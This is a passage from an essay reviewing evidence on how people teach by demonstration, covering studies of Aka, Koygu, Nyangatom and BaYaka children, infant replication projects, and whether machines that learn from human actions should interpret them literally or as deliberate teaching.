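Caregivers demonstrated tasks such as chopping with a knife and digging for roots. The sample contains 169 instances of teaching in 112 episodes, or about 11 episodes per hour. Episodes averaged 20 seconds, and nearly half lasted less than three seconds. Caregivers never used motherese.

The rate of teaching is probably higher than it would be over a whole day. Most of the filming was done in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp, and Hewlett and Roulette acknowledge that this may have increased teaching. About a quarter of the instances were negative feedback or redirection, which many people would call discipline.

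Infants copied a skill immediately after about 40% of the demonstrations and attention-drawing cues. Of the 25 imitations in the videos, 17 happened during an episode of teaching. Hewlett and Roulette take this as evidence against the view that children in such societies learn mainly by watching, without being taught. But they counted only imitation that came shortly after the infant had seen the action, so they would have missed an infant who watched people cut meat for weeks and then picked up a knife.

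The videos also can't show whether caregivers chop differently for an infant, because the camera followed the infants and did not record the same adults chopping alone. The study of macaque mothers made this kind of comparison. A similar study of people could film a cook or carpenter working alone and with a beginner watching.

### Is teaching rare?

In *Teaching*, Lancy argues that teaching is very rare across cultures and through history, and that it spread largely because of modern economies. He bases this on four successive reviews of what anthropologists, and later also historians, have written about childhood. In these accounts, children learn mostly on their own initiative, by watching, imitating, playing and helping, and some parents consider teaching harmful.

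Lancy also criticises the theory of natural pedagogy for relying on laboratory studies of middle-class Hungarian families. In many societies, infants spend much of the day tied to someone's back or facing away from the person holding them, so they can make little eye contact. He describes a study by Göncü and colleagues (2000) in which researchers gave mothers toys and asked them to introduce their children to the toys. Village mothers let the children play alone and went back to their chores. The experiments on motionese may therefore depend on parents who already think it is their job to demonstrate a toy.

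Kline's *How to learn about teaching* attributes much of the disagreement to definitions. Psychologists tend to define teaching by the intention to help someone learn. Many cultural anthropologists have in mind the Western classroom, where a teacher explains things in words and everyone recognises it as a lesson. Biologists define teaching by what the behaviour does. Under the criteria Caro and Hauser proposed in 1992, an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only when a naive learner is present, gains nothing immediate from the change, and thereby helps the other learn.

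Kline gives the example of a weaving apprenticeship in which the master sits beside a boy at the loom and demonstrates simple patterns for him to copy. Lancy and a co-author did not count this as teaching, because the boy had already done menial work in exchange for it and the master explained little in words, although he was clearly showing the boy what to do. Whether the experiments count as teaching also depends on the definition. The pianists were teaching if intention is enough, but a biologist would first want evidence that their exaggerations help students. The jumper board experiment comes closer to meeting biologists' criteria, because demonstrators gave up points for extra jumps and observers then judged the jumpers more accurately.

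The dispute is also partly about facts. Hewlett and Roulette quote an earlier article in which Lancy calls teaching rare in these accounts "even if defined, minimally, as self-conscious demonstration", but the Aka videos contain about three demonstrations an hour. The written record is weak evidence that teaching is rare, since an anthropologist can easily miss a lesson that lasts three seconds. Even Hewlett, who had seen Aka parents teach infants to use axes and digging sticks 40 years earlier, was surprised by how often the videos showed teaching.

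But ten hours of video from one society cannot show that teaching is common everywhere. *The cultural evolution of teaching* concludes that people teach in all cultures but differ greatly in what they teach and how. Among the Tsimane' in Bolivia, for instance, people talk to toddlers for less than a minute per daylight hour.

### Older children, families at home and hunters

Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, followed 59 children aged 3 to 18 in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. About half were Koygu, who identify as hunters, and the rest were Nyangatom, who herd livestock. The researchers recorded 341 occasions on which a child learned something, which is fewer than three an hour, even though the count included learning by watching and practising. The Aka rate for teaching alone was about four times as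 high. The children's ages and activities may explain some of this difference. The method may too, because Hewlett and Roulette could replay their videos and count lessons lasting a few seconds.

The share of learning that involved teaching also varied with age. It was 52% for the youngest Koygu children, 31% for those aged 7 to 12 and 55% for adolescents. Among the Nyangatom, the figures were about 40%, 35% and 75%. Bira and colleagues counted commands, teasing and storytelling as teaching, so demonstrations made up only part of these shares.

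Teaching was more common for what Bira and colleagues call opaque knowledge, such as marriage norms or the uses of medicinal plants, where watching does not reveal how an action leads to its result. Compared with other ways of learning, teaching was 15 percentage points more likely to concern opaque knowledge and 8 points less likely to concern complex but visible skills, such as herding or boat-making. The result for opaque knowledge is partly circular, because one criterion for calling something transparent was that children could learn it just by watching. But the researchers also classified complex skills as needing some instruction, and teaching was not more common for them.

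*Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* reports a similar division, in which children were taught abstract information but learned skills they could see by observation or imitation. If this is typical, people may often see no need to demonstrate the kind of movement that researchers ask for in the xylophone and toy experiments. The coloured tiles differ because nobody can tell whether a tile is safe by looking at it.

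*Naturalistic Parent Teaching in the Home Environment During Early Childhood* (Della Porta, Sukmantari and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings from around 1990 of 39 families in Canada, each with two children aged about 4 and 6. The researchers identified 1,033 teaching sequences in 111 sessions with both parents present, or about six an hour if each session lasted the planned 90 minutes. On average, parents demonstrated something in 15% of the sequences about knowledge (which included the rules of games), 11% of those about skills and 2% of those about behaviour and attitudes.

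These percentages leave out silent demonstrations, which matter most for comparing showing with doing. Della Porta and colleagues counted an action as teaching only if the parent explained it in words, so a father who silently tied a shoe more slowly to let his son follow would not appear in the data.

Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022), in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, found that direct instruction was the most common kind of teaching among BaYaka adolescents learning to hunt with spears. Demonstration may therefore not be the main way of teaching even a physical skill, and experiments in which demonstrators cannot talk may exclude the most common way.

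### How the laboratory may change the results

Instructions and payments probably make people show more than they otherwise would, but neither the grid experiments nor the stone-tool experiment varied them separately, so how much each adds is unknown. Aka caregivers demonstrated without a request or a bonus, so neither is necessary.

Showing is also easier when the demonstrator gives up little compared with what they can gain, as on the coloured tiles and the jumper board. In the hurried collecting game used to compare showing with telling, most demonstrators played for the highest score. This suggests that time pressure reduces showing, but the games differed in too many other ways to be sure. A better test would use one board and vary only the penalty for each step or the time allowed.

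A short list of possible goals helps demonstrators work out what would distinguish one goal from another. Outside the laboratory, they may not think of the learner's wrong ideas at all. With the block machine, for example, most teachers gave examples that were sufficient only for a learner who considered a short list of rules. A short list may also hide how much learners benefit from knowing that someone is teaching them.

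The effect of having no live learner is harder to determine. Demonstrators who can't see a learner's mistakes can't correct them, which would make showing less useful than it is in everyday life. In the boat game, which used live pairs, many teachers became more consistent over the rounds. But people who demonstrate to an imagined or future learner also can't see when the learner has understood, so they may exaggerate for longer than they would with a live one.

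Online samples could also push the results either way. Inattentive participants add noise, which makes a standardised difference smaller. People may also care less about informing an anonymous stranger than a colleague or their own child. But experienced participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly. Repeating the grid experiments in person, with pairs who know each other, would help separate these possibilities.

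The disguised puzzle box at the zoo suggests that laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary life, at least for learners. In an equivalent test for demonstrators, researchers would have to observe them without telling them that the study is about teaching.

### Which adult results have been repeated

A direct replication repeats the same procedure with new people, so it tests whether the first result was a fluke. A related experiment with a different task tests whether the idea applies more widely, but if it fails, either the idea or the new task could be the cause. The table lists the main adult results beside the experiments that come closest to repeating them.

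| Result | Closest repeat | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers mark the corners of a rectangle | Boat game with live pairs | Same group, different task |
| Demonstrators take more informative routes on a grid | Jumper board | Same team, different task |
| Observers learn more from these routes | Jumper board; teaching compared with imitation in stone-tool making | Same team, different task; another group, different skill |
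| Observers judge more accurately if they know the demonstrator is teaching | Jumper board, where it made no difference | Not supported, but a small benefit remains possible |
| Pianists exaggerate loudness contrasts when teaching them | Second piece of music; later experiment with simulated students | Same team; supported by the first, not clearly by the second |
| Walkers who take detours seem to be communicating | Preregistered repeat | Same team, direct replication |
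| Teachers start with clear examples of graspable objects | Lines that differ only in length, where most teachers started at the boundary | Same researcher; a predicted exception, not a replication |

The evidence on detours is the most secure in one respect, because the researchers fixed their plan in advance and found a similar correlation. However, it concerns how people interpret movement, not whether demonstrators change theirs. The evidence that demonstrators change their routes on grids comes from three experiments, one of which, with 58 people, is reported in three papers. All three experiments found a difference, but the same team designed and analysed them. An outside team could most usefully repeat the jumper experiment with its original boards, payments and measures, and state its predictions about risky jumps in advance.

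### A benchmark from 67 laboratories

The ManyBabies Consortium (2020) tested a well-known effect across many laboratories in *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference*. Its members played the same recordings to infants on four continents. The infants looked at an unrelated picture or light for an average of 8.2 seconds while hearing infant-directed speech and 7.4 seconds while hearing adult-directed speech. About 59% showed a preference for the infant-directed recordings, and the standardised difference was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.42).

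An earlier meta-analysis of published studies had found 0.67. (Another version of the consortium's abstract, by Frank, Alcock and colleagues, gives this figure as 0.72.) The difference between the meta-analysis and the consortium's estimate does not by itself show that the published effect was twice as large as the true one, or that every other effect in the field should be halved.

Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, report that the original meta-analysis contained incorrect effect sizes and included or left out some conditions inappropriately. After researchers corrected it and added newer studies, it also gave an effect size of 0.35. The large gap therefore cannot be explained simply by the effect shrinking when many laboratories tested it.

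Published effects often turn out to be too large, however. Kvarven and colleagues, cited by Zettersten and colleagues, compared 15 meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. The results differed significantly in 12 cases, and the effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large on average. Publication bias could not fully explain this, according to a later analysis. Some of the difference may arise because a meta-analysis combines many versions of an experiment, while a multi-laboratory replication uses just one.

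The details of a procedure can change the size of an effect considerably. In the ManyBabies Consortium's data, the effect was 0.51 in laboratories where infants had to turn their heads and 0.29 where they looked at a single central screen. Laboratories chose their own method, so their skill or experience may also have contributed to the difference. The effect rose from 0.35 to 0.48 when the analysis included only infants who had completed at least eight trials.

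Another effect disappeared altogether. Marcus and colleagues (1999) reported that 7-month-olds could learn an abstract pattern from syllables, such as "ga ti ti", and recognise it in new syllables. Their three experiments, with 16 infants each, gave effect sizes between 0.76 and 1.19. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again in 30 laboratories, with 650 infants in the main analysis, and found strong evidence for no effect. So a large effect can fail to replicate even when one team has found it in three experiments and dozens of later studies seem to support it.

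This is a reason to be cautious about the grid experiments, which also found a few large effects and came from one team. But infant looking times are an indirect and noisy measure, whereas the adults in the grid experiments understood the task and were trying to inform someone. It would be surprising if paying people to inform a partner did not change their routes at all. The size of the change is much less certain, and there is no reliable way to correct the estimate using the infant studies.

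A replication can allow for this by including enough people to detect a smaller effect. The Show group's extra jumps correspond to a d of 1.17 in a sample of 80. A new study would need about 95 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect half that size, and about 210 for one a third that size.

The benefit of knowing that a demonstrator is teaching would be much harder to confirm. If the true odds ratio is 1.14, even the coloured-tile experiment, with 1,856 observers, had only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. The same design would need roughly 3,500 observers for an 80% chance.

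## What happens when a machine assumes that people are teaching it

The designer of a machine that learns from people's actions must choose between a literal learner and a pragmatic one. Either choice will sometimes be wrong, because some users are teaching and others just want to get something done. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to interpret a teacher literally or to assume that someone who is only doing a task is teaching.

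### Four pairings

Either kind of person can meet either kind of machine, which makes four pairings. Person and machine share a payoff, such as the points the machine goes on to earn or the accuracy of its guess about the goal. If U(person, machine) stands for this payoff, the ranking is

U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

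1. By definition, the pragmatic machine is the best response to someone who is showing, so the literal machine cannot do better with that person.
2. By definition, showing works at least as well as doing when the learner is literal.
3. By definition, the literal machine is the best response to someone who is doing, so the pragmatic machine cannot do better with that person.

The two mistaken pairings rank second and last. The proof requires that people's attempts to teach don't make things worse for a literal learner, though the teaching can be imperfect. It has a stricter requirement for the machine, which must have an accurate model of the kind of person it expects.

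The grass and pavement example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a delivery robot watches one walker and then decides whether to cross the lawn. Crossing gains 3 points if the grass is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the grass is allowed exceeds 1/4. After seeing the walker take the pavement, a literal robot puts this probability at 1/3 and crosses, while a pragmatic robot puts it at 1/5 or less and stays off. Both robots cross if the walker used the grass. The table shows the average payoff when half of all lawns are allowed.

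| Walker | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Showing, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| Showing, always takes allowed grass | 1.00 | 1.50 |

When the walker is only walking somewhere, not teaching, the pragmatic robot misses half of the allowed lawns because it treats an arbitrary choice of the pavement as a warning to stay off the lawn.

The theorem guarantees that the literal machine has the better worst case, which is a reason to call it more robust, but not a reason to prefer it for every group of users. The two mistakes involve different people, and a designer cannot choose who the users are, so the designer needs to know how much a pragmatic machine gains with teachers and loses with everyone else. In the table, it loses 0.25 with a walker who is doing and gains 0.125 or 0.5 with one who is showing. It is therefore better on average if more than two thirds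 of walkers are showing when the gain is 0.125, or more than one third when the gain is 0.5.

### The test with people's routes

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile routes from 2016. Each machine calculated the probability of each of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours, then guessed the most probable one. A guess counted as correct only if it was right about all three colours.

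As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic machine did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal machine did with the Show group. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic machine should be at least as accurate as the literal one with the Show group, whose members were trying to teach. It was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant. The pragmatic machine was more accurate when Milli and Dragan simulated demonstrators who followed the showing model exactly, so the discrepancy must arise because real people differ from the model.

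Milli and Dragan conclude that the machine should be literal whether or not the person is teaching. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because it is a non-significant difference on one board, with about 30 people in each group. The pragmatic machine may still have a small advantage.

The settings may also have put the pragmatic machine at a disadvantage. Ho and colleagues had chosen them in 2018 to produce realistic routes, not accurate guesses. Better settings might have helped, but a designer would also struggle to find them, since it is hard to know in advance how strongly real users will favour informative actions.

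### Teachers who are sometimes just doing

One possible explanation is that people who are asked to teach sometimes just do the task. The showing model described only 70.0% of the Show group better than the doing model did, whereas the doing model was the better description of 89.7% of the Do group. The true share of teachers in the Show group may be somewhat higher, because this method mistakenly classified about 10% of the Do group as teachers, although they had nobody to teach.

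Milli and Dragan simulated two kinds of mixture to see how much this could matter. In the first, demonstrators followed the showing model 70% of the time and the doing model otherwise. The pragmatic machine's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. These figures imply that the pragmatic machine was right only about two thirds of the time when a simulated demonstrator was just doing the task.

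In the second mixture, a person could switch between doing and showing at every step. If w is the probability of choosing a step by the showing model, then

Mixed(a | s, R) = w × Showing(a | s, R) + (1 − w) × Doing(a | s, R)

A value of w = 0.5 fitted the Show group as a whole best, but even w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because the pure models treat some moves as almost impossible. With the λ of 0.08 that Ho and colleagues used for simulated doers, a step that needlessly loses 2 points has a probability of about 1 in 70 billion. A single such step makes the model fit very badly, and mixing in even a little of a model that gives the step a higher probability greatly improves the fit. The mixture's good fit is therefore weak evidence that people switch between doing and showing.

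The pragmatic machine was right 97% of the time when every simulated demonstrator had w = 0.5, but only 90% of the time when each had the value that best fitted one of the real participants. Many of the participants' values were near one end of the scale or the other. The machine is accurate with people who teach half of the time but not with people who hardly teach at all, so testing it only on a group's average tendency can overstate its accuracy.

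Mixing does not explain the whole gap, however. Even at 90%, the pragmatic machine was more accurate than the literal one in simulation, but it had no advantage with real people. People must also depart from the model in other ways. On the first grid board, for example, they swerved on their way to a goal for no reason that the model includes. Milli and Dragan's main argument for the literal machine is that it seems to tolerate these unknown departures better.

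### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by having the pragmatic machine assume the mixture, a more accurate model of people. The mixture predicts people's steps much better, but the machine's guesses about the colours did not improve. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen.

Suppose that people have either goal A or goal B and take one of three routes. A machine gives the two goals equal probability before it sees a route. It could use either of two models of how people behave:

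| | People with goal A | People with goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed routes | 2 left, 1 middle | 2 middle, 4 right |
| First model | left 2/3, middle 1/3 | middle 1/3, right 2/3 |
| Second model | left 2/3, middle 1/3 | middle 2/3, right 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed routes exactly and gives them four times the probability that the second does. But the machine has to infer goals from routes. Under both models, the left route always means A and the right route always means B, so only the three people on the middle route matter. The first model gives each of their true goals a probability of 1/2, which multiplies to 1/8, or 0.125. The second gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, which multiplies to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (The paper has one factor of 2/3 too many here, which would reverse the result.)

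The example works only because the machine also wrongly treats the goals as equally likely, when twice as many of these people have goal B. The second model overestimates how often people with goal B take the middle route, which happens to offset that mistake. If the machine started with the correct probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the first model would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second only 16/125 (0.128).

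The general point still holds, because every practical model of people is wrong somewhere. A model can predict people's actions well by capturing habits that reveal nothing about their goals, such as a preference for routes with a single turn, and still misjudge the few steps that distinguish one goal from another. Designers should therefore test a model on people whose goals they already know and count how often it infers the right one. Training a model directly to infer goals is harder, because each calculation has to include all the possible goals.

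### Why human observers gained a little

People who watched the same routes did slightly better if they had read that their partner was teaching, with odds of a correct answer 1.14 times as high. Ho and colleagues scored people on each colour separately, whereas the machine had to get all three right. The two measures can give different rankings. Suppose that over two rounds, a literal machine gets all three colours right once and none right the other time, while a pragmatic machine gets two right each time. The pragmatic machine gets more colours right, four instead of three, but never gets all three right in the same round.

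But stricter scoring does not necessarily hide a benefit. If mistakes about different colours were independent, an odds ratio of 1.14 would raise accuracy from 75% to 77% for single colours and from 42% to 46% for getting all three right. The difference in scoring could therefore explain the contrast only if the pragmatic machine's mistakes were spread over more rounds.

Ho and colleagues' simulated observers also watched people's routes, and the pragmatic one showed the same kind of advantage as the people who knew about the teaching. But Ho and colleagues measured how much probability these observers gave to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted only the machine's best guess, which ignores any gain in confidence. This difference in scoring may be why the two teams reached different conclusions about similar models. It can't explain why people improved, because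 people's answers were also scored only as right or wrong. Ho and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could score both machines by colour to test whether the scoring explains the teams' different conclusions.

The results may not conflict, because the benefit to people was barely significant and the machine's small disadvantage with the Show group was not significant. With the Do group, the pragmatic assumption seems to have made the machine less accurate, while people who wrongly believed that someone in that group was teaching showed no sign of doing worse. They may have given the instruction little weight when the route looked like ordinary behaviour, which a machine with a fixed assumption cannot do.

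### The case for pragmatic machines

The argument for pragmatic machines is that people who want help have a reason to be informative, as in the paperclip example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Fisac and colleagues add that a robot should expect people to be informative when it interprets what they do.

In one simulation, a person wants soup but the robot initially believes that the goal is salad. The person waits for one turn. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and never corrects its belief, so the benefit comes entirely from how the pragmatic robot interprets them.

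The team's gain depends on how reliably the person chooses good actions, which Fisac and colleagues varied with the parameter β. The table shows how often the team cooked the correct recipe of the four.

| Person's choices | Person ignores the robot's inferences, robot is literal | Person is informative, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
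| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These simulations don't pair a pragmatic robot with a person who ignores what it might infer, which is the case that worries Milli and Dragan. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a person and a robot can settle on different conventions. Pressing a blue button could mean "bring the blue object" or, if both parties expect it, "bring the red one". People tend to choose the obvious convention, and a robot would have to choose the same one.

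Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan more directly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They can make a square by putting both new blocks at the side, or an L by putting one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the square, but the robot initially gives it a probability of 1/4.

If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises the probability of the square to 2/5, but the L is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the square is impossible. Either way, the person cannot get the square. A pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as meaning the square, because someone who wanted the L could have started on top to signal it without losing anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control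 over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

But this control is useful only to people who know how the robot will interpret them. Suppose a quarter of users want the square and the rest want the L. If users always signal their goal, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape every time and the literal one 75% of the time. If users who want the L start at the side or on top at random, the pragmatic robot's success rate falls to 62.5%, while the literal one's stays at 75%. However, a user who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to start on top next time, whereas a user who wants the square can't learn any way to get it from the literal robot.

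### When real people use pragmatic machines

Recorded routes cannot show whether people adapt to a machine, because the demonstrators never saw how it responded. Studies with live users have been more favourable to pragmatic machines. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), people gave examples to a machine that had to find the program they had in mind. Judging by the reported regression, they initially needed about 6 symbols per task with a pragmatic machine and 8 with a literal one. People chose examples about as efficiently as the model's ideal teacher when the machine was pragmatic, but less efficiently when it was literal, which suggests that the examples people naturally give suit a pragmatic learner.

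*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) compared the two kinds of machine on regular expressions, formulas that describe patterns in text. Most participants (86.6%) preferred the pragmatic machine, and the same share said they spent less effort with it. They also felt less frustrated and more confident in their examples, but no less hurried. These answers describe people's experience of the machines, which may not match how often the machines found the right pattern.

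Similar benefits can occur when people teach in words. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), people taught programs by commenting on their behaviour. A "pragmatic" program, with built-in assumptions about what people's comments imply, outperformed a "literal" one (p = 0.019). The estimated difference was 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). This result supports taking implied meaning into account, but it does not test the showing formula, which the pragmatic program did not use and which failed on the tile routes.

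People who give a machine examples or comments, as these users did, have little reason to do so except to inform it, so the machine is unlikely to mistake ordinary activity for teaching. The demonstrators on the tiles, by contrast, were trying to reach a goal and win points as well as teach, and they were teaching an unknown person, not a machine whose guesses they could see.

### Choosing a design

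A literal machine is therefore the safer default when people are mainly doing their own tasks, while a pragmatic one is easier to justify when they are giving it examples or explanations. A machine used in both situations can treat teaching as a possibility instead of assuming it.

In the pavement example, suppose the machine assigns probability t that the walker is a teacher who always uses allowed grass, and 1 − t that the walker is just doing the task. After seeing the walker use the pavement, the machine's belief that the grass is allowed is (1 − t) ÷ (3 − t). This is 1/3 when t = 0, 1/5 when t = 1/2 and 1/21 when t = 0.9. It reaches 0 only if the machine is certain that the walker is a teacher. Such certainty is dangerous because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0, whatever the machine sees later.

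The machine could also estimate t separately for each person, which makes sense because people vary so much, but there is little evidence yet that this improves its inferences. Milli and Dragan write in their introduction that estimating how pedagogic each person is made no difference. However, the results they describe in detail seem to use the same mixture for everyone, so individual estimates still need a clearer test.

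Recognising a teacher is also difficult. In the tile experiment, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that did not know whether it was being taught, and it only weakly distinguished Show routes from Do routes. They did not report whether it inferred the colours from those routes better than a literal observer would. Asking users whether they are teaching would help, but it would not be enough. Everyone in the Show group was told to teach, yet the showing model was not the best fit for 30% of them.

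People also teach robots in ways other than demonstrating. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted people's ideas for teaching robots into five groups of signals, including praise or criticism, corrections and demonstrations. Another group was deliberately watching the robot without stepping in, for instance to let it become more independent or to see whether it had learned. A machine that detected teaching only from unusual movements would miss this. It could also misinterpret the silence, since a person who says nothing may be testing the robot, approving of what it does or paying no attention.

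Helping people to teach avoids some of these problems. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, even if that means making them simpler. The second inequality in their proof shows that better teaching cannot make a literal machine do worse, whereas making the machine pragmatic can. The short instructions in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments had already made people better at teaching literal learners.

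Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tested whether such improvements last. They judged demonstrations by how well the robot performed after learning from them, and used augmented reality to guide people based on the results. A successful demonstration can still teach the robot poorly. In their simulations, every demonstration completed the task, but variation in the path, the angle of contact or the timing reduced the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points.

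In an experiment with 20 beginners, training made people's demonstrations more useful to the robot even after the guidance was removed. Two months later, although the trained participants had not practised further, the robots they taught still had higher success rates on new tasks. The advantage was 24 percentage points for avoiding obstacles and averaged 39 points for handling unfamiliar fruits. With so few participants, the true benefits could be considerably smaller or larger. The skill may also be specific to the kind of robot. A machine that copies movements may learn best from consistent demonstrations, while one that infers goals may benefit from the varied routes that people chose on the coloured tiles.
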